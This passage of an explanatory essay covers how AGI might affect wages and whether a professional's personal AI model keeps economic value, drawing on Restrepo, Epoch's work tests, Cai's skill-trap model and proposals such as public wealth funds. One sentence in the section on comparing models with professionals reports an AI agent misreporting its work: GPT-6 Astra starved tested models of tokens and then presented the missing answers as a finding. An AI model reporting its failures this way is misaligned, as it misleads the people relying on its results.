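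Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He suggests that energy and food production are bottlenecks, while hospitality, the arts and customer support may be supplementary. Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did it, the amount would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using computers was worthwhile. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

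Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce as they used to, which would raise total output. That can't happen in his model, because competitive markets already produce as much as possible. The proof assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which would make this outcome less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

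Even in his more hopeful case, almost all the growth goes to the owners of computing power, and labor's share of total income approaches zero. An individual's pay can also drop suddenly. If computing power is plentiful but AI still needs better algorithms, workers who can do something AI can't will earn a premium. They lose it when AI learns the last of their tasks, because they have no other work to move to.

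This limit is harsher for a personal model than for a person. Unlike the adjuster's own work, her model uses computing, so it can earn money only by using less than its competitors. Suppose a general model needs ten units to settle a claim and hers needs six, because it has already learned what to look for. At $3 a unit, hers saves $12. If the next general model also needs six, hers saves nothing. If she could settle the claim herself in an hour, that hour would still be worth up to $18, the price of the computing it would save.

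The cost of reproducing her model also limits its price. Restrepo's economic model leaves out the one-off cost of teaching AI a particular skill, but a buyer would consider it. If an insurer could build an equally good model for $50,000 and use it on 100,000 claims before it went out of date, she could charge only about $0.50 a claim more than her running costs. The earlier estimates for her 10 million tokens showed that training is already cheap, so most of the $50,000 would pay for collecting examples and checking results. An insurer with good records would spend less.

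*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes the assumption that enough computing can replace any kind of work.

If computers can't do some essential physical task at all, the economy will still need people, however much computing power there is. Climbing onto a wet roof to look for hail damage might be such a task for a while. But the insurer would be paying the inspector to climb, which a model of her judgment can't do.

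### Who gains when AI can work alone

Restrepo's limit applies once AI can do everything. Before then, who gains depends partly on whether AI only gives advice or also does the work itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies this with a model in which people have limited time and differ in knowledge. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones, as a trainee adjuster takes a strange claim to a senior colleague. Firms can add AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge.

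| What the AI can do | Least knowledgeable people | Most knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Only give advice | Gain the most | Do worse than if AI could also work alone |
| Work alone, with a trainee's knowledge | Lose | Gain |
| Work alone, with a senior's knowledge | Gain | Gain |

An AI that only gives advice helps trainees with hard problems without competing for their routine work, but it competes with senior staff by making their advice less scarce. If the AI can work alone but knows only what a trainee knows, it takes over routine claims, and senior staff use it to apply their expertise to many more cases. If it can work alone and knows as much as senior staff, trainees get cheap help, the best experts get cheap labor, and the less expert senior staff have to go back to routine work.

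These results help explain why the customer service assistant, which only suggested replies, helped beginners most, while insurers have cut job postings more for junior adjusters than for senior ones. They also give governments a choice, because output is higher when AI can work alone, but the least knowledgeable people benefit more when it can't.

The best experts gain in this economic model without owning any AI. Every firm can use the same agents, and experts are valuable because they have limited time and can solve problems the agents can't. A personal model good enough to solve those problems would remove that scarcity. The expert would then depend on fees from her model, and competition from other experts' models could lower those fees.

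### How general models compare with professionals

General models still fall short of professionals in much real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which score highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

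Epoch had published a similar test a month earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

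Some of the mistakes were failures of judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, a client who had moved out of her condo asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a large tax break, but it didn't warn her, as a good accountant would have without being asked, that she would lose the tax break if she waited until about September 2027.

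Mollick (2026) is more favorable in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds it well behind people on parts of many tasks, and he points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. His view is compatible with Epoch's results, since a model can do most of a task as well as an expert and still spoil it with one mistake.

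Models are also improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using computer programs and took about 40 minutes a task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

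A personal model's value could therefore disappear suddenly. Suppose a general model's settlements are nearly good enough, but an employee must spend $15 worth of time checking and correcting each one. If the adjuster's model is only slightly better but needs no checking, it is worth $15 a claim. It loses that value once a general model is also good enough to use unchecked. One of Epoch's tasks has already reached that point. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

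#### Whether private data still helps

These tests compare general models with people, so they don't measure how much a personal model would add, but one of Epoch's tasks suggests it could add something. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Training a model's weights on the designer's work might have taught it what the examples didn't, though Epoch didn't try this.

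The evidence is better for models trained on data from whole organizations. The fine-tuned models that beat general ones on warranty repairs and management research both learned from many people's decisions. There seems to be no comparable evidence that a model of one professional's judgment beats the newest general models at her job. An insurer would also compare her model with a general model that can search the insurer's claim files, which is harder to beat than a general model alone.

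### Expertise goes out of date

Expertise can lose value even if AI stops improving, because the world changes. In Cai's *The AI Skill Trap* (2026), the best way to do a job drifts over time, and a worker produces more the closer she gets to it. If she stops learning, her expected squared error grows according to

*next year's error = ρ² × this year's error + drift*

where ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of this year's conditions carry over to the next. Suppose ρ is 0.9, the drift is 1, and the adjuster stops updating her model when its error is 1. The error is 1.8 after one year and 3.0 after three. If she keeps working and makes one new observation a year, itself with an error of 1, her own error settles at about 0.6. After three years, the model's error is five times hers.

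How quickly knowledge goes out of date depends on the kind of knowledge. Repair prices may change within months, while the signs of an old leak probably stay the same for decades. But long-lasting knowledge is also easier for a general model to learn, since more people have had time to write it down or leave examples of it.

The adjuster has to keep learning to keep her model current, but relying on the model may stop her from learning. Cai models people as learning quickly when they do a job themselves and slowly when they delegate it to AI, while the AI learns from a shared record of what workers do. Someone who delegates gets better results today, but her skill declines and she mostly adds the AI's own answers to the record. If her skill is below a certain level, rebuilding it would take too much of her career to be worthwhile, so she stays dependent on AI. People who start above that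 level keep practicing and become experts. The workforce in Cai's model therefore splits into two groups, even though everyone has the same job.

Cai calls this a trap and finds it worst when everyone starts with little skill, as recent graduates do. AI use then averages 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner trying to maximize welfare would cut it to 0.39, raising lifetime welfare by 11.8% in the long run. Including the transition, the gain is only about 0.3%, because output falls while people rebuild their skills. Even the planner leaves some people dependent on AI. Making AI twenty times better at learning from data doesn't solve the problem, because the record would still contain little that was new.

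These figures come from a simulation, so they show how such a trap could work but not how common it is. Cai also cites real-world evidence, including a 25% fall in weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT's release.

Ownership might help with one cause of the trap. Workers in Cai's model have no reason to care about the quality of the shared record, because each of them has so little effect on it. An adjuster who owns a model trained on her own decisions would care, because careless delegation would make her model worse. She might handle one claim in ten without AI to stay in practice and give the model new decisions to learn from. This would cost her some income now, and competitors who didn't do it could charge less for a while.

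A trainee gains less than an experienced worker from owning a model of her own decisions. If she has used AI since her first day, the model will mostly repeat what the AI told her. She would need to work for years without much AI help before she had a distinctive model to sell, and it isn't clear who would pay her to do that if AI already did beginners' work more cheaply.

Cai expects the problem to be smaller where results are easy to check, because AI can learn from the results no matter who did the work. The adjuster's new decisions about suspected fraud would therefore add more to her model than her new repair estimates would.

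### What might keep its value

Some reasons to need people don't depend on them being better than AI at the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that if companies use AI agents faster than people can check them, some of the apparent output will be worthless or harmful. It predicts that people will remain valuable for deciding what to do, verifying the results, taking on liability and giving things meaning.

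Because a model can't lose a license or pay damages, liability is a good reason to need a person or a company, but it does little to justify a personal model. Suppose the law required a licensed adjuster to approve every injury settlement, and each approval took ten minutes. An adjuster working 2,000 hours a year could approve 12,000 settlements, forty times the 300 claims she used to handle. The law would preserve the role without protecting most adjusters' jobs. Without such a law, the insurer could accept liability for a general model's mistakes, since bearing risk is its business.

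Trust also belongs mainly to the living person. If the adjuster promised to honor her model's offers, the model would be worth more to the insurer than an identical one without her promise. That extra value would disappear if she died, sold the model or refused to honor one of its offers. She would also have to limit how much it did in her name, or risk her reputation on letters she hadn't read.

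Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human for long. He asks whether anyone would refuse an AI therapist that was always available, never tired and better than the best human therapists. In his model, a preference for the "human touch" only increases the amount of computing that AI needs to compensate for it. That is more plausible when people want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, than when they want to deal with a person. Someone whose house has burned down might want to talk to somebody who can understand what it is like to lose a home, and more computing might not change that. This preference would help human insurance adjusters keep some work, but it wouldn't favor their personal models over a general one, since neither is human.

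Taste is the best candidate for something a personal model can hold. If customers want designs in one architect's style, a model of her style could serve them even when she isn't working. But competitors can train their own models on her published work, as researchers did cheaply with novelists, so she would need legal protection or customers who cared that the design was really hers. Her model also holds only part of the value of her past work, and if tastes change, it will keep producing last year's style until she develops a new one.

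Control of access can last longer than any of these, because better AI doesn't remove the need for permission. Suppose 400 landlords let the adjuster keep detailed records of their buildings and allow no one else to see them. An insurer that wanted to know the condition of a roof before a storm would have to deal with her, however good its general model was. Her position would depend on access to the records rather than her expertise, so she could sell it to somebody else. But the landlords could give a competitor the same permission, and satellite images or cheap sensors might replace some of the records.

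### Other sources of security

A personal model is risky to depend on for economic security because better general models tend to reduce both its value and its owner's wages at the same time. Other arrangements could pay people more when AI does well, although most of them provide little bargaining power.

| Source of security | Income | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | Dividends and gains, if the companies profit | None without a controlling stake |
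| Public wealth fund | A payment to each citizen | Only through politics |
| Rights to computing power | Rent from whoever uses it | Some, if computing is scarce and many owners act together |
| AI that makes workers more valuable | Higher pay | Yes, while the workers remain hard to replace |

Shares are the simplest of these, but people need money to buy them. At a return of 4% a year, an investor would need about $1.95 million to replace the median adjuster's salary. Shares in AI companies may also gain less than AI's progress would suggest, since price wars like the one Forlini describes pass much of the benefit to customers. Owning shares across the whole economy would reduce that risk.

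A public wealth fund would include people with no savings. A $10 trillion fund earning 4% a year could pay about 270 million American adults roughly $1,500 each annually. Citizens couldn't pressure the companies by refusing to work, but they could vote out a government that stopped the payments. That protection depends on elections continuing to matter, and Drago and Laine worry that they may not.

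Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. In his model, the price of a unit of computing settles at a constant level while the total keeps growing. A right to a fixed number of units would therefore provide a steady income, while a right to a fixed percentage of all computing would provide an income that grew with the economy. The difference would soon be noticeable, because the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns at first and eventually no more than other investments, so early owners would benefit most.

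Owners of computing power could also threaten to withhold it. One person's share, like one person's data, would usually be too small for anyone to miss. A public body that held a tenth of the supply could cause serious damage by switching it off, at least until companies built replacements. Its members would have leverage only through whatever say they had in its decisions.

AI that makes workers more valuable could give them income and leverage without requiring them to own anything, as in the earlier example where the adjuster and an AI were complements. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) defines pro-worker AI as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Of the five types of technology it considers, only technology that creates new tasks for people is certain to do this. Automation certainly doesn't, and tools that make workers more effective or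 let new people do expert work may or may not.

Companies have limited reasons to build pro-worker AI. The Hamilton Project argues that leading firms expect to make more money by automating expertise, and that the industry's focus on AGI pushes them in the same direction. It recommends taxing spending on workers and machines more equally, funding useful projects in health care and education, and giving workers a say in how employers use AI. It also recommends laws against "expertise theft" to strengthen people's ownership of their abilities and creative work. Such laws would help people who own personal models, although the Hamilton Project proposes them partly to preserve people's reasons for learning new skills.

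Another of its recommendations is to loosen licensing rules so that people with AI tools can do work now reserved for licensed professionals. This could reduce some experts' bargaining power. A nurse might benefit from taking on some of a doctor's tasks, and patients might pay less, but the doctor would be easier to replace. New tasks may not protect workers forever either. For example, an adjuster might start auditing an AI's decisions, but the next AI could learn to do the auditing from the records of those audits.
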